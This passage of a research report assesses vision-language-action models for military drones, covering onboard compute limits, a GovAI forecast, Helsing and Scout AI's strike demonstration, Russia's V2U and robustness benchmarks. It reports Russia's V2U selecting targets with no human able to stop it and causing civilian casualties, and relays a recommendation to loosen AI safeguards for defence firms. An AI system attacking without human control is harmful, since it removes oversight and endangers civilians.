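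Other teams measured much longer delays. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) reports simulated flights in which an 11-billion-parameter model took more than 31 seconds on average on hardware with limited computing power, and delay was the main cause of failure. Small models can also be slow. The VLM in *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) needed less than 1 GB of graphics memory but took about 2.75 seconds per request when run entirely on board.

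Tests on an ordinary computer can miss such problems. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) compared how small language models ran on a Mac and on a drone's computer board. The models ran 12 to 17 times slower on the board, and the same model file gave some different answers there. Three of four specialised decision models that had done well on the Mac did not answer any questions on the board. An army should therefore ask for results from tests on the drone's own computer.

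### Navigation and the final approach

A slow model can still navigate well if faster software works beneath it. If the order is "go to the ridge and watch the road", the ridge doesn't move, so a direction that is half a second old is still nearly right. Between the model's updates, the flight controller can correct for gusts, and a safety module like VLA-AN's can help the drone avoid trees. The drone can also slow down when the model needs more time.

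This division of labour helps less when the drone is approaching a moving target. A truck driving at 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres, roughly its own length, in half a second, so even a fast, precise controller would fly the drone to where the truck had been.

Terminal-guidance software avoids this by tracking the target in every camera frame. At 30 frames a second, a drone flying at 20 m/s moves only 0.7 metres between updates. A designer could therefore have the VLA find the truck and then hand over to a tracker. The drone would hit the truck more reliably, but the tracker only follows a patch of the image and can't check whether the patch shows the right truck. A VLA as fast as VLA-AN could keep checking during the approach, making 10 to 15 decisions over the last 100 metres but only about one over the last 10.

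Smaller models may narrow the gap. At OpenFlyV2's rate of ten action chunks a second, a drone flying at 20 m/s covers only 2 metres between updates. Current onboard VLAs are thus fast enough to fly a drone to a ridge and watch a road, but a conventional tracker is still better for the last seconds of an attack on a moving vehicle.

### GovAI's forecast

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published a paper in November 2026 on when this might change. It covers general-purpose AI, including models much larger than any current VLA for drones. The paper assesses what these models can do for drones today, compares their computing needs with what different platforms can carry, and forecasts when a model as capable as today's best could run on board.

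GovAI finds that general-purpose AI can't yet match human drone operators, who can both react quickly and notice that a situation has changed. Small models respond quickly but can't handle many of the complex tasks and decisions of a real battlefield. Large models can make complex decisions that take context into account, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably in changing conditions, and they are too slow for many fast-paced tasks.

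GovAI estimates that systems as capable as today's frontier AI will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years, if current limits on drone hardware remain and models keep becoming more efficient at the current rate.

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but suppose one has a trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need 500 GB of memory. A model of the same ability would have to be 50 times smaller to fit into 10 GB, which would leave some room on an Orin NX. The size would have to halve between five and six times, about once every two months to reach the goal in one year or once every six months to reach it in three. If the trend slows, the estimate is too optimistic. Cheaper or lighter memory would make it too pessimistic, but memory prices have risen this year.

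GovAI stresses that the forecast only concerns when drones could physically carry such a model. The model would still have to perform the tasks well and respond quickly enough. It might fit into 10 GB and match today's best on written tests, but only after generating thousands of tokens of reasoning, which would take too long in a fast attack. Many missions, probably including watching a road, don't need frontier AI, though working out why a convoy has stopped might.

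GovAI expects armed forces to field less robust systems anyway, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly troops. It recommends that the US military keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* similarly finds that drone autonomy is improving but that drones still need significant pilot involvement.

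### Ways around the limit

The most obvious remedy is to make the model smaller. Besides quantisation, developers use distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Better software can also free up memory without changing the model. According to 凤凰网, some robot makers saved 15 GB this way and could move from a 64 GB module to a 32 GB one. But *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* notes that even compressed models struggle to respond quickly enough for real-time flight, and Wu and colleagues consider stable drone control under aggressive quantisation an unsolved problem.

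A larger drone could carry the computer for several small ones. The Matrice 300 figures above suggest that a big drone can power a T5000 and still fly for a useful length of time. The small drones would need a radio link to it, but the link would be short and therefore harder to jam. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so the same transmitter's signal is 100 times as strong at 1 km as at 10 km. But the enemy can disable the whole group by shooting down one expensive aircraft. GovAI expects sophisticated autonomy to appear first on small numbers of large systems like this and on offboard computers, while cheap mass-produced drones have more limited abilities.

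Offboard computing lets a drone use the largest models, but only while its link works. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* also tested a compromise in which the drone runs the visual encoder and a remote computer runs the rest. This took about 2.09 seconds, which was 24% less than running everything on board but considerably longer than running everything in the cloud. It also cut the graphics memory needed on the drone by 59%. However, if the link fails, the drone has only part of the model, so this design is poorly suited to contested environments. It would be better to have a large remote model plan the mission and a complete small model on board carry it out. If the drone lost contact, it could then continue with its last order, but it couldn't get a new plan.

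Finally, a large model can write the drone's control software before take-off. Its speed then hardly matters, because the drone carries only the finished program. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, AI models wrote software for a small drone that had to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs, which built the underlying test, Drone-Bench, divided the job into five parts and compared the results with software its own team had written with AI's help.

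The best of the 15 models, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the team's software on four of the five parts in its best attempts, and on three parts on average. It failed to build a map of the office. When Andon Labs tried the model's software on a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the team's version did, but flew the drone into a wall it had misidentified as a doorway. The drone flew slowly and in only one office, so the test is weak evidence about combat.

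Software written in advance also lacks the main advantage of a VLA. If the order changes in flight from "watch the road" to "watch the bridge", a program without a language model can respond only if its author prepared for that change.

### Closed and open-weight models

Running a model on a drone requires a copy of its parameters, and the leading American companies keep theirs private. GovAI lists several consequences. Drone developers can't train these models further on military data. Safeguards against misuse make it harder to use them for writing military software. The companies put little effort into making their models run outside data centres, and they may refuse to allow copies in combat zones, where an enemy could steal them, for example from a downed drone.

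Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, but the best ones are Chinese, according to GovAI. The US military may therefore have to choose between a Chinese model, which could contain unacceptable vulnerabilities, and a possibly weaker American one. GovAI suggests that American companies consider building models that the military could buy and run on small computers, and that they give vetted defence firms access to less restricted coding tools. It acknowledges valid safety concerns about speeding up autonomous drone development, but thinks the companies should weigh them against the risk of falling behind.

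GovAI's concern is most convincing for models that plan missions or interpret complicated scenes, where general ability matters most. It is weaker for models that steer, because Wu and colleagues' results suggest that flying skill comes mainly from flight training and much less from general training on pictures and reasoning. A country with good flight data might therefore build a competitive VLA on a somewhat weaker open model.

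Developers can also use a large closed model to adapt a small open one, and only the small one would have to run on the drone. The aerospace engineer Holder asked several large models to adapt an open-weight VLM so that it would steer in the direction of arrows in simple images. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, met the full requirements without human help. The task was much easier than real flight.

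## Who is building such models for armed forces, and are they deployed?

The two well-documented efforts to build VLAs for armed forces are the partnership between Helsing and Mistral in Europe and Scout AI in the United States. Neither is known to have put a VLA into military service. Steckler, who studied the US military's use of AI for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found in August 2026 that systems combining camera images with language-based reasoning remained "largely confined to simulations and demonstrations". That leaves room for exceptions, some of which may be secret. But the autonomy drones are known to use in war today comes mostly from much simpler software, which doesn't need orders in ordinary language.

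### Helsing and Mistral

Helsing and Mistral announced their partnership on 10 February 2025, during an AI summit in Paris. Mistral trains large language models, while Helsing already had strike drones in use in Ukraine and worked on electronic warfare for the Eurofighter jet. Mistral could plausibly provide the backbone and Helsing the vehicles and flight data, but the companies didn't say in the announcement who would do what. They also named no vehicle, customer or delivery date, so it is hard to tell whether the work is on schedule.

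Helsing and Mistral have not publicly announced a VLA product from their partnership. Helsing's press releases from September 2025 to June 2026 cover an autonomous fighter jet, an AI upgrade for the Eurofighter, underwater vehicles and reconnaissance from space, but none announces a VLA. Mistral's April 2026 page on the partnership doesn't name a product either.

In June 2026, Helsing (2026) presented Area 9, a research division headed by Antoine Bordes. Its first project was Centaur, an AI pilot for air combat. Helsing describes Centaur as "deployed" on the Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter, but this seems to refer to flights over the Baltic in 2025 in a joint project with Saab. Großwald's *Helsing Moves From Software Into Hardware* mentions these flights and adds that Centaur is the basis for the CA-1 Europa, an autonomous fighter of three to five tonnes that Helsing hopes to have in service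 around 2029.

Centaur controls an aircraft directly, so it does more than an orchestrator. But Helsing doesn't mention any ability to take orders in ordinary language, and a model without language input isn't a VLA in the strict sense.

Area 9 also launched the RX-1, a robot for outdoor research that Helsing is making available to universities. The first two partners are ETH Zurich and INRIA in Paris. The RX-1 could be useful for VLAs, because most existing robot recordings come from robot arms indoors. Helsing has described the robot's purpose only in general terms, as research on AI and autonomous systems.

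Helsing has no public VLA product that an army could evaluate today, but it is too early to conclude that the partnership has failed. The partnership is less than two years old, and Helsing allows about four years between the CA-1's unveiling and its entry into service. Defence companies also have good reasons not to publish what their models can do.

### Clarity

In November 2026, Helsing launched Clarity, a software platform that helps armed forces identify targets from data. It provides information to people and weapons but doesn't steer a vehicle, so it isn't a VLA.

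Suppose a drone is already watching the road from the ridge. Clarity could combine the drone's video with satellite data, written reports and information from the unit's other systems to identify a vehicle on the road as a rocket launcher. It would then show the evidence to an operator. If the operator decided to attack, Clarity would prepare the information the weapon needs.

Clarity uses hundreds of AI agents for this work, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*. The agents share one body of evidence and one ontology, a common scheme for how the data fit together. Helsing trained the underlying models on real operational data, synthetic data and simulations. The company says that an operator selects each object to attack and authorises every hand-off to a weapon, and that Clarity records each decision with the name of the person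 who made it. Customers run the platform on their own servers and can connect it to weapons from any manufacturer. In principle, those weapons could include a VLA-controlled drone.

Helsing's chief technology officer, Rob Fink, says Clarity's abilities range from understanding several kinds of sensor data to reasoning and planning (Linnemann, 2026, *Clarity*). These are abilities of a VLM and a planner. Clarity may therefore not need a VLA to deliver faster decisions, one of the things Helsing promised in 2025.

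Helsing hasn't disclosed whether any armed force uses Clarity or when it will enter service. Linnemann points out that only actual use can show whether Clarity speeds up the analysis of battlefield data. The Pentagon and NATO already use Clarity's main competitor, Maven, from the American company Palantir.

### Scout AI's funding and vehicles

Scout AI has shown more of its work. Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded the company in August 2024 and announced $15 million in seed capital in April 2025. The venture arm of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, co-led the round with one other investor. By then, Scout AI had two prototypes, a ground vehicle called G01 and a drone called A01, operating autonomously at its test site in California's Santa Cruz Mountains. The Fury model ran both, according to Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital*.

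James Gadea of Booz Allen's venture arm gave two reasons for the investment: VLAs should cope better with the many rare situations on a battlefield, and soldiers could direct the vehicles by text or voice. An orchestrator on top of ordinary autopilots could also provide text or voice control. Handling rare situations is a better argument for a strict VLA, because a model that steers by each new image might react sensibly to something no programmer foresaw. But rare situations also have the fewest training examples, so tests would have to confirm this.

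Otis said that Scout AI trains its system on human behaviour, which suggests that it trains by imitation, as other VLA developers do. According to Flaherty, spoken comments from the company's field tests are transcribed, and a cloud tool from Nominal automatically matches them to the vehicle's video and telemetry (its record of speed, position and so on). Engineers can then look up what the vehicle was doing and what its cameras recorded when a comment was made.

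These recordings combine images, language and movement, the three things a VLA has to connect. They would need some work before a VLA could train on them, because it learns from instructions such as "drive around the fence" rather than descriptions such as "it nearly hit the fence". Otis also said that the tool would help Scout AI grow from tens of vehicles to the largest autonomous fleet in defence, which suggests that it had only tens of vehicles in early 2026.

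On 29 April 2026, Scout AI announced another $100 million from investors, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scout AI raises $100M Series A funding*. Adcock contrasted the company with AI firms that were "stepping back from defense". GovCon Wire puts its Pentagon contracts at $11 million, so investors have committed about ten times as much as the Pentagon. That isn't unusual for a young company, but it makes the funding better evidence of investors' expectations than of soldiers' needs.

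Scout AI's Fury is unrelated to the FQ-44A Fury, an uncrewed jet made by Anduril that the US Air Force is buying. *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force gave the jet that name in September 2026.

### The strike demonstration

In February 2026, Scout AI published a video of its Orchestrator commanding a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. TechSpot's report on a closed military test there appears to describe the same event. Together, the two accounts give the following sequence:

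1. A commander entered an objective in ordinary language.
2. The Orchestrator wrote a mission plan and submitted it to the commander for approval.
3. The ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones.
4. One drone identified the target, an unarmed truck, and the Orchestrator redirected the other vehicles.
5. A drone flew into the truck and detonated an explosive charge.
6. The Orchestrator assessed the damage.

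Scout AI says that it used no script and no manual control. This is a real achievement because the system had to coordinate different kinds of vehicles and change their tasks when it found the truck. However, neither account reports the number of attempts or failures, or whether there were other trucks the drones could have mistaken for the target. Scout AI also advertises that the Orchestrator works with degraded communications, but its release includes no results from a test with jamming.

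One successful video is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that works half the time would need only two attempts on average to produce one. A tester would need 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 95% of the time.

Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, thinks the United States has to deploy AI to remain competitive. But according to TechSpot, he also says it is hard to verify that such models are reliable and secure, when related civilian models sometimes fail at far simpler tasks such as online shopping. A demonstration can't establish reliability or security, because the company chooses the place, the target and the weather, and nobody is trying to hide the target or break into the software. An army also has to find out whether ordinary soldiers can operate and repair the system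 without the company's engineers.

At the time of the demonstration, Scout AI estimated that it needed at least another year of development before deployment, which means early 2027 at the earliest. It then had four Pentagon contracts and was competing for another, on controlling swarms of drones.

### Which part of Scout AI's system is a VLA?

The Orchestrator plans but doesn't steer, so it isn't a VLA in the strict sense. The smaller models on the vehicles received its tasks and, according to TechSpot, issued "sub-commands" to the drive systems and flight-control AI. That description is too vague to show whether they are VLAs. Suppose one of them receives the task "find the truck on the road". It is a VLA if it takes in each new camera image and outputs a speed and a rate of turn, but a planner if it outputs "fly to the bend in the road, then search to the north" and leaves the flying to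 other software.

The driving and flight software could also contain a VLA, but only if it receives language as well as images. A conventional flight controller that receives a target speed is not a VLA.

Scout AI's description leaves it unclear whether every vehicle runs a VLA. The company says the Orchestrator tasks each vehicle in natural language, which only makes sense if the vehicle has a model that can process language. But the Orchestrator also sends structured instructions, which would work with an ordinary autopilot. Possibly Scout AI's own vehicles run a VLA and receive sentences, while other manufacturers' vehicles receive structured instructions. This would fit GovCon Wire's statement that the company's technology builds on its VLA, and the earlier description of Fury as a model that issues motor commands.

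The ground vehicle is the most likely place for a strict VLA, since it can carry a much larger computer than a drone and can slow down or stop while the model runs. The demonstration probably involved a VLA, but the newsworthy part, coordinating several vehicles in a strike, came from the Orchestrator. GovCon Wire calls the company's orchestration platform Ox, which may be a new name for the same product.

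### Other programmes

Other companies and governments are working on related systems. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) describes the plans of Rivet, an American startup. Its chief executive envisions a soldier using the glasses to command an AI agent, which would then command robots and drones. The agent would be an orchestrator, and the robots and drones wouldn't need a VLA.

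In September 2026, the British defence ministry offered up to twelve British firms access to data from Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs for training drone-swarm models. The data contain more than six million object detections, according to Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms* (2026). The firms' proposals must benefit both countries.

Such data are rare and valuable because they come from a real war. A detection usually records what an object is and where it appears in an image, such as a box labelled "tank" around a tank. Detections can teach a model to recognise a tank under trees or through smoke, but not to fly, because they don't record what the pilot did next. To train a VLA, the British firms would also need flight video with the pilot's commands and a description of the task. Ukrainian pilots fly so many missions that their units could build a huge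 collection of these recordings if they saved the commands along with the video.

In October 2026, Campbell and Slayton reported in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* that the US Army had also tested robots at Fort Knox that can find enemy targets and coordinate attacks. Neither ability requires a VLA, since a conventional object detector can find a tank and a fixed set of rules can assign two drones to it.

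### The autonomy now in use in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of uncrewed vehicles a year. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Many now include some AI, but Steckler finds that most are only as effective as their pilots.

The most useful addition is terminal guidance. Some Ukrainian drones can also recognise and classify targets automatically, or navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with known terrain or measuring their own movements. Steckler points out that American weapons and aircraft have used versions of these ideas for decades. The main changes are price and scale. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for about $300 per drone.

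Steckler also cites a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army would need fewer than two drones on average to get one to the target, compared with five to ten before. Assuming a drone costs $500, the cost per arrival falls from $2,500–5,000 to little more than $1,000, even with a $300 module on each drone. However, the strikes remain imprecise, so a drone that arrives may still do little damage.

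A VLA for attack drones would have to compete with this module. Once a pilot has flown the drone close to a target, understanding language adds little, and the computer needed to run a VLA would probably cost more than the module. A VLA has better prospects in missions that occupy a pilot for a long time, such as searching a forest edge or watching a road, because it could free the pilot for other work.

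Swarming is less advanced than terminal guidance. Drones in a swarm exchange information so that they can map an area or divide up targets, but the links between them are vulnerable to jamming, and at least one pilot still controls the group. In January 2026, the chief executive of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated", even though the company sells autonomy for drones. Orchestrators also rely on communication between vehicles, which is a reason to be cautious about them too.

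Many Ukrainian units control their drones through fibre-optic cables, which reduce the need for a drone to act alone. Demand for onboard autonomy will therefore depend partly on how well the cables keep working and whether armies run out of trained pilots.

### Russia's V2U

In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS report, Bondar (2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, called V2U, in combat. The drone has caused civilian casualties, but Russia has continued to develop and use it.

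The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian technical analysis. Intercepted V2Us lacked the communication equipment an operator would need to control them, but had a computer powerful enough to run AI software for perception and decisions. In combat, V2Us flew where communications were jammed, selected targets independently and coordinated in groups, apparently by recognising visual markings on one another.

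The missing equipment is strong evidence that nobody could approve or stop an attack once the drone was on its way, but weaker evidence about how the drone chose its target. A person could have chosen the target before launch by loading a location or a picture of a particular building. The observed behaviour makes this less likely as a general explanation, but an observer can't see what the software computed. Bondar's other sources include more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, who are a party to the war. Bondar also checked technical interpretations with foreign experts on the Russian military.

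Four months later, Steckler stated that all uncrewed systems still require at least one human pilot. Steckler was discussing Ukrainian and American systems, and the statement is probably true of nearly all drones in the war. If Bondar is right, V2U is an important exception.

V2U is not evidence that Russia has fielded a VLA. Bondar attributes Russia's progress to narrow machine-learning functions built into drones and battlefield software, and explicitly not to a breakthrough in frontier AI. A drone with no link to its operator can't receive new orders in flight, so a language interface could help only before launch. V2U therefore shows that an army can remove human control without waiting for VLAs.

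Russia has access to much of what it needs to build a small VLA. Its developers adapt foreign open-weight models, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, for government and military use. Mistral is Helsing's partner, but Russia doesn't need its consent to use an open-weight model. Most of the hardware is also foreign. More than half of the 705 AI-relevant components identified in Russian uncrewed systems came from US-based companies, as did 57% of the processors. Less than 9% of the components came from China. Steckler notes that Russia obtains NVIDIA's Jetson computers through grey-market suppliers.

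Bondar describes how Russia adopts new drones, a pattern that could also apply to VLAs. Civilian engineers and volunteers build a drone in a garage, units try it at the front, and the state pays for mass production only if it works. Private drone schools then teach soldiers to use it and pass the soldiers' complaints on to the engineers. If a small VLA proved useful at the front, Russia might therefore adopt it quickly, even if it had not led its development.

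### American operations, trials and new commands

The US military already uses language models in war, but in software for analysts. Palantir's Maven system originally relied on computer vision to find objects in images. According to an official cited by Steckler, computer vision increased the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude, a language model, raised the number to 5,000.

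In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. That is far below 5,000, which suggests that processing targets was no longer the main limit. Steckler argues that the faster strikes have not led to strategic success. Maven was easier to introduce than a VLA would be, because it runs on large computers and doesn't have to keep an aircraft flying.

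The US Army's recent vehicle trials have been more modest. In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg took part in Project Sandhills 2.0, which tested how uncrewed systems could help troops breach obstacles under fire. The equipment included autonomous trucks, drone swarms, mine detectors and robots that carry breaching charges or tools. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that soldiers planned the flight routes for their small drones, as they would for a waypoint autopilot. A turret for shooting down drones could fire only with a person's authorisation.

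In July, the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields and complex obstacles, and it plans to assess the unit in early 2027. Breaching is a sensible first use of autonomy because the job is extremely dangerous for people, the obstacle doesn't move, and a robot that clears mines doesn't have to select a human target.

Oliverio also cites Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, two retired soldiers who argue that autonomy will change how a brigade fights only when the brigade has enough autonomous systems performing enough different missions. On this view, an impressive demonstration with three or four vehicles matters less than whether an army can buy, transport and repair hundreds of them.

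The Pentagon is reorganising to reach that scale. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across all the armed services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon aims to establish it by 1 October 2027 but still needs legislation from Congress. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will try out a new way of buying equipment, in which soldiers work directly with companies and frontline units have more say over money. Each military department will also introduce careers for specialists in autonomous warfare.

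A day after Hegseth's speech, the acting Army secretary ordered the Army to create a separate Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Its priorities include autonomous reconnaissance, target acquisition and combat vehicles, with purchases and fielding by fiscal 2028. The two commands could help a company like Scout AI find a customer, because buying autonomy will now be someone's job. They could also duplicate each other's work. Neither command is evidence that VLAs are ready, and conventional autonomy could meet most of the Army's priorities.

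### What slows adoption

Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, also interviewed experts from the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, industry and academia. The resulting paper identifies eight barriers to autonomous drones in the US military: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing requirements, integration difficulties and limits imposed by oversight.

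The technical problems come first because the other barriers matter only once a drone works. One problem is that the best object detectors that can run on small devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

A shortage of training data is another problem. The driverless-car company Waymo has recorded more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, about 50 times the amount of robot data used to train π0. Its cars still need remote human help in difficult situations. No comparable collection exists for battlefields. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the service's data were scattered and unlabelled, and the Navy saves only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produce.

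Cultural resistance can delay even technology that works. The Army first paired crewed helicopters with drones in Iraq in 2006, but Steckler describes the two decades since as stagnation. The Army also took twelve years to replace its fitness test. These cases fit Horowitz's theory, which Steckler cites, that the speed of adoption depends on both money and how much an organisation has to change internally. By that standard, a terminal-guidance module is easy to adopt because the pilot's job stays nearly the same. A VLA that lets one soldier direct many vehicles would be harder to adopt because it would change the size of units, their training and their officers' role.

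Mass production of autonomous drones would require substitutes for Chinese components, and those substitutes don't yet exist. More money or a new command can't solve this quickly.

Steckler expects a total war with a country like China to remove most of the barriers, because political leaders would pay for research, shorten reviews and accept more risk. Some technical and industrial problems would remain, and the war might be over before the military had reorganised. Ukraine offers a partial test of this argument. It is fighting for its survival and adopts new drones very quickly, yet most of its drones still depend on pilots. This suggests that American bureaucracy isn't the main reason VLAs are missing from the battlefield. But Ukraine's drones have to be cheap, so a richer army might find uses for VLAs that Ukraine can't afford.

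Steckler's paper recommends that the Pentagon improve testing and oversight but keep them strict, since soldiers won't use systems they don't trust, and carelessly delegating lethal decisions could endanger them and make conflict more likely. Testing will probably slow VLAs more than it slowed terminal guidance. Testers can check whether a tracker stays on a vehicle at different speeds and in different light, but they also have to test a VLA with different orders, and soldiers can phrase the same order in countless ways.

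## How reliable is such a model when conditions change?

A VLA can complete more than 95% of the tasks on a standard test and still fail at most of them after someone moves the camera. The usual test is LIBERO, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) in which a simulated robot arm carries out 40 tasks, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks hardly differ from the training tasks. The instructions, objects and background are the same, and the objects' starting positions differ too little for a person to notice, so a high score mainly shows that a model can repeat what it has practised.

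A drone flying to a ridge will meet light, weather and terrain that its training flights didn't include. Researchers have therefore begun to deliberately vary the test conditions. Most of these tests use simulated robot arms, so they are better evidence of VLAs' typical weaknesses than of their success rates in flight.

### Moving the camera and the objects

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models and changed one aspect of the LIBERO tasks at a time. The full test set has 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026). These are the success rates in per cent for three of the models, including OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA:

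| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position or field of view | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Starting position of the arm | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Layout of the objects | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

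Changes to the camera and starting position reduce performance the most, probably because they alter where everything appears relative to the arm. A drone's camera moves constantly, so its training flights cover many viewpoints. But mounting the camera at a different angle, or moving the model to another type of drone, could have a similar effect.

The good results for lighting may not carry over to drones. OpenVLA-OFT and some of the other models have a second camera on the arm's wrist, where the view changes little with the light. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three such models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. OpenVLA has only the main camera, and changes in lighting reduced its success rate to 4.4%.

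Several models performed almost as well with extra objects on the table, but much worse when the target was moved. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the target was more than a short distance from its usual place. π0.5, the successor to π0, tolerated about twice that distance. The arm reached for the spot where the object had been during training, even when the researchers had removed the object.

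### Better scores and harder tests

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *Kairos* (2026) reports an average of 85.7% for π0.5 in a comparison, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model. The model in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reaches 94.5% with a changed camera, although moved objects and changed tasks remain difficult for it.

Part of this progress may come from training models specifically for the test. The Kairos team, for example, trained its model on LIBERO-Plus data before testing it. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. For camera changes, π0 scores 15.8% in Fei and colleagues' results but 61.0% in the Kairos comparison.

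Success rates also drop sharply in newer tests with different disturbances. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, with 13,200 disturbed trials per model. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. π0.5 did best, falling from 97% to 63%. Two models that both scored 95% under normal conditions were almost eight percentage points apart under disturbance, so a buyer can't use the normal score to choose the more robust one.

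*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes that happen while the robot is working, such as an object that moves or a camera that fails. These changes lowered the average success rate of 17 robot models, most of them VLAs, by 26.5 percentage points. π0.5 succeeded in only 8.1% of trials with a changed camera, compared with 75.8% on LIBERO-Plus.

The same study included two versions of OpenVLA-OFT that differ mainly in whether their training data contained LIBERO-Plus variations. The version trained with the variations scored 59.2% when conditions differed from the start and 63.8% when they changed during the task, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% for the version trained without them. Training on one set of changes apparently did not help the model handle a different set. This matters for armies because nobody can list in advance every condition a drone will meet.

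Combined changes can be worse than each change alone. In one case, five models each succeeded in at least 69% of trials under either of two changes, but in only 9% to 13% under both. If the effects of the two changes had been independent, OpenVLA-OFT would have succeeded in about 66%. However, there were only eight test tasks, and scores close to 12.5%, or one in eight, suggest that the models could still do one task but almost never the other seven. The drop may therefore depend on those particular tasks.

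### Does the model use the order?

Rewording the instruction did fairly little harm in the table above, but this may be because the instruction had little effect on the model's actions to begin with. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model would follow orders soldiers phrase in their own way. Fei and colleagues suspected this explanation and gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup, with both on the table, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup as before. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a string of random letters led to nearly the same movement as the real instruction.

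*LangGap* (2026) explains how a model can learn to ignore language. The LIBERO benchmark usually has only one task for each arrangement of objects on the table, so a model can tell what to do from the picture alone. *LangForce* (2026) tested this on another benchmark by training a model without instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them.

VLAs do use language at least some of the time. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the instructions given to π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and measured the effect inside the part of each model that produces movement. In both models, the effect was strong when the instruction was empty or had its directions swapped, such as "left" for "right", but much weaker when it named an object that wasn't in the scene. This is worrying for military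 use. If a soldier orders a drone to watch a bridge and there is no bridge, the drone should stop or ask, but the weak effect suggests it might carry on with whatever the scene resembles.

A model may do the right task in the wrong way. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) finds that current models are poor at following instructions about how to carry out a task. On a battlefield, an instruction such as "stay below the tree line" can be as important as the destination. Similarly, some driving models in *Language2Drive* (2026) took nearly the same path when given opposite instructions. Sa and colleagues add that developers train and test all current VLAs only in English, so how well they follow orders in Ukrainian or German is unknown.

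An army can check fairly easily whether the model is following its orders. It can start the drone repeatedly from the same place with the same view and give it a different order each time. If the flights look alike, the model is relying on the camera image instead of the orders.

### Tests on drones

The clearest evidence from real flights comes from *π, But Make It Fly* (Tucker, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which adapted π0 to a small drone with a gripper. The team trained the model on 270 piloted demonstrations and 50 synthetic flights. In one task, the drone had to fly through a gate that stood in one of two positions, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The team then shifted and rotated the gate within three areas and flew five trials in each. The drone failed every trial in two areas and succeeded in two of five in the third. In one area it consistently flew past the gate, and in another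 it hit the gate.

Five trials are too few to give a precise rate, but the drop from 95% is too large to be chance. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the model had learned its few training flights too closely. The drone did somewhat better with unfamiliar objects, picking up a sandwich in seven of ten trials but a bag of crisps in only one.

More varied training probably helps. Liu and colleagues trained OpenFlyV2 on simulated flights in ten environments, and its success rate was only about 12 percentage points lower in unfamiliar simulated places than in familiar ones. The model in *WorldFly* (2026) had a 31% success rate at street intersections it hadn't seen in training, about three times that of a drone model based on π0.

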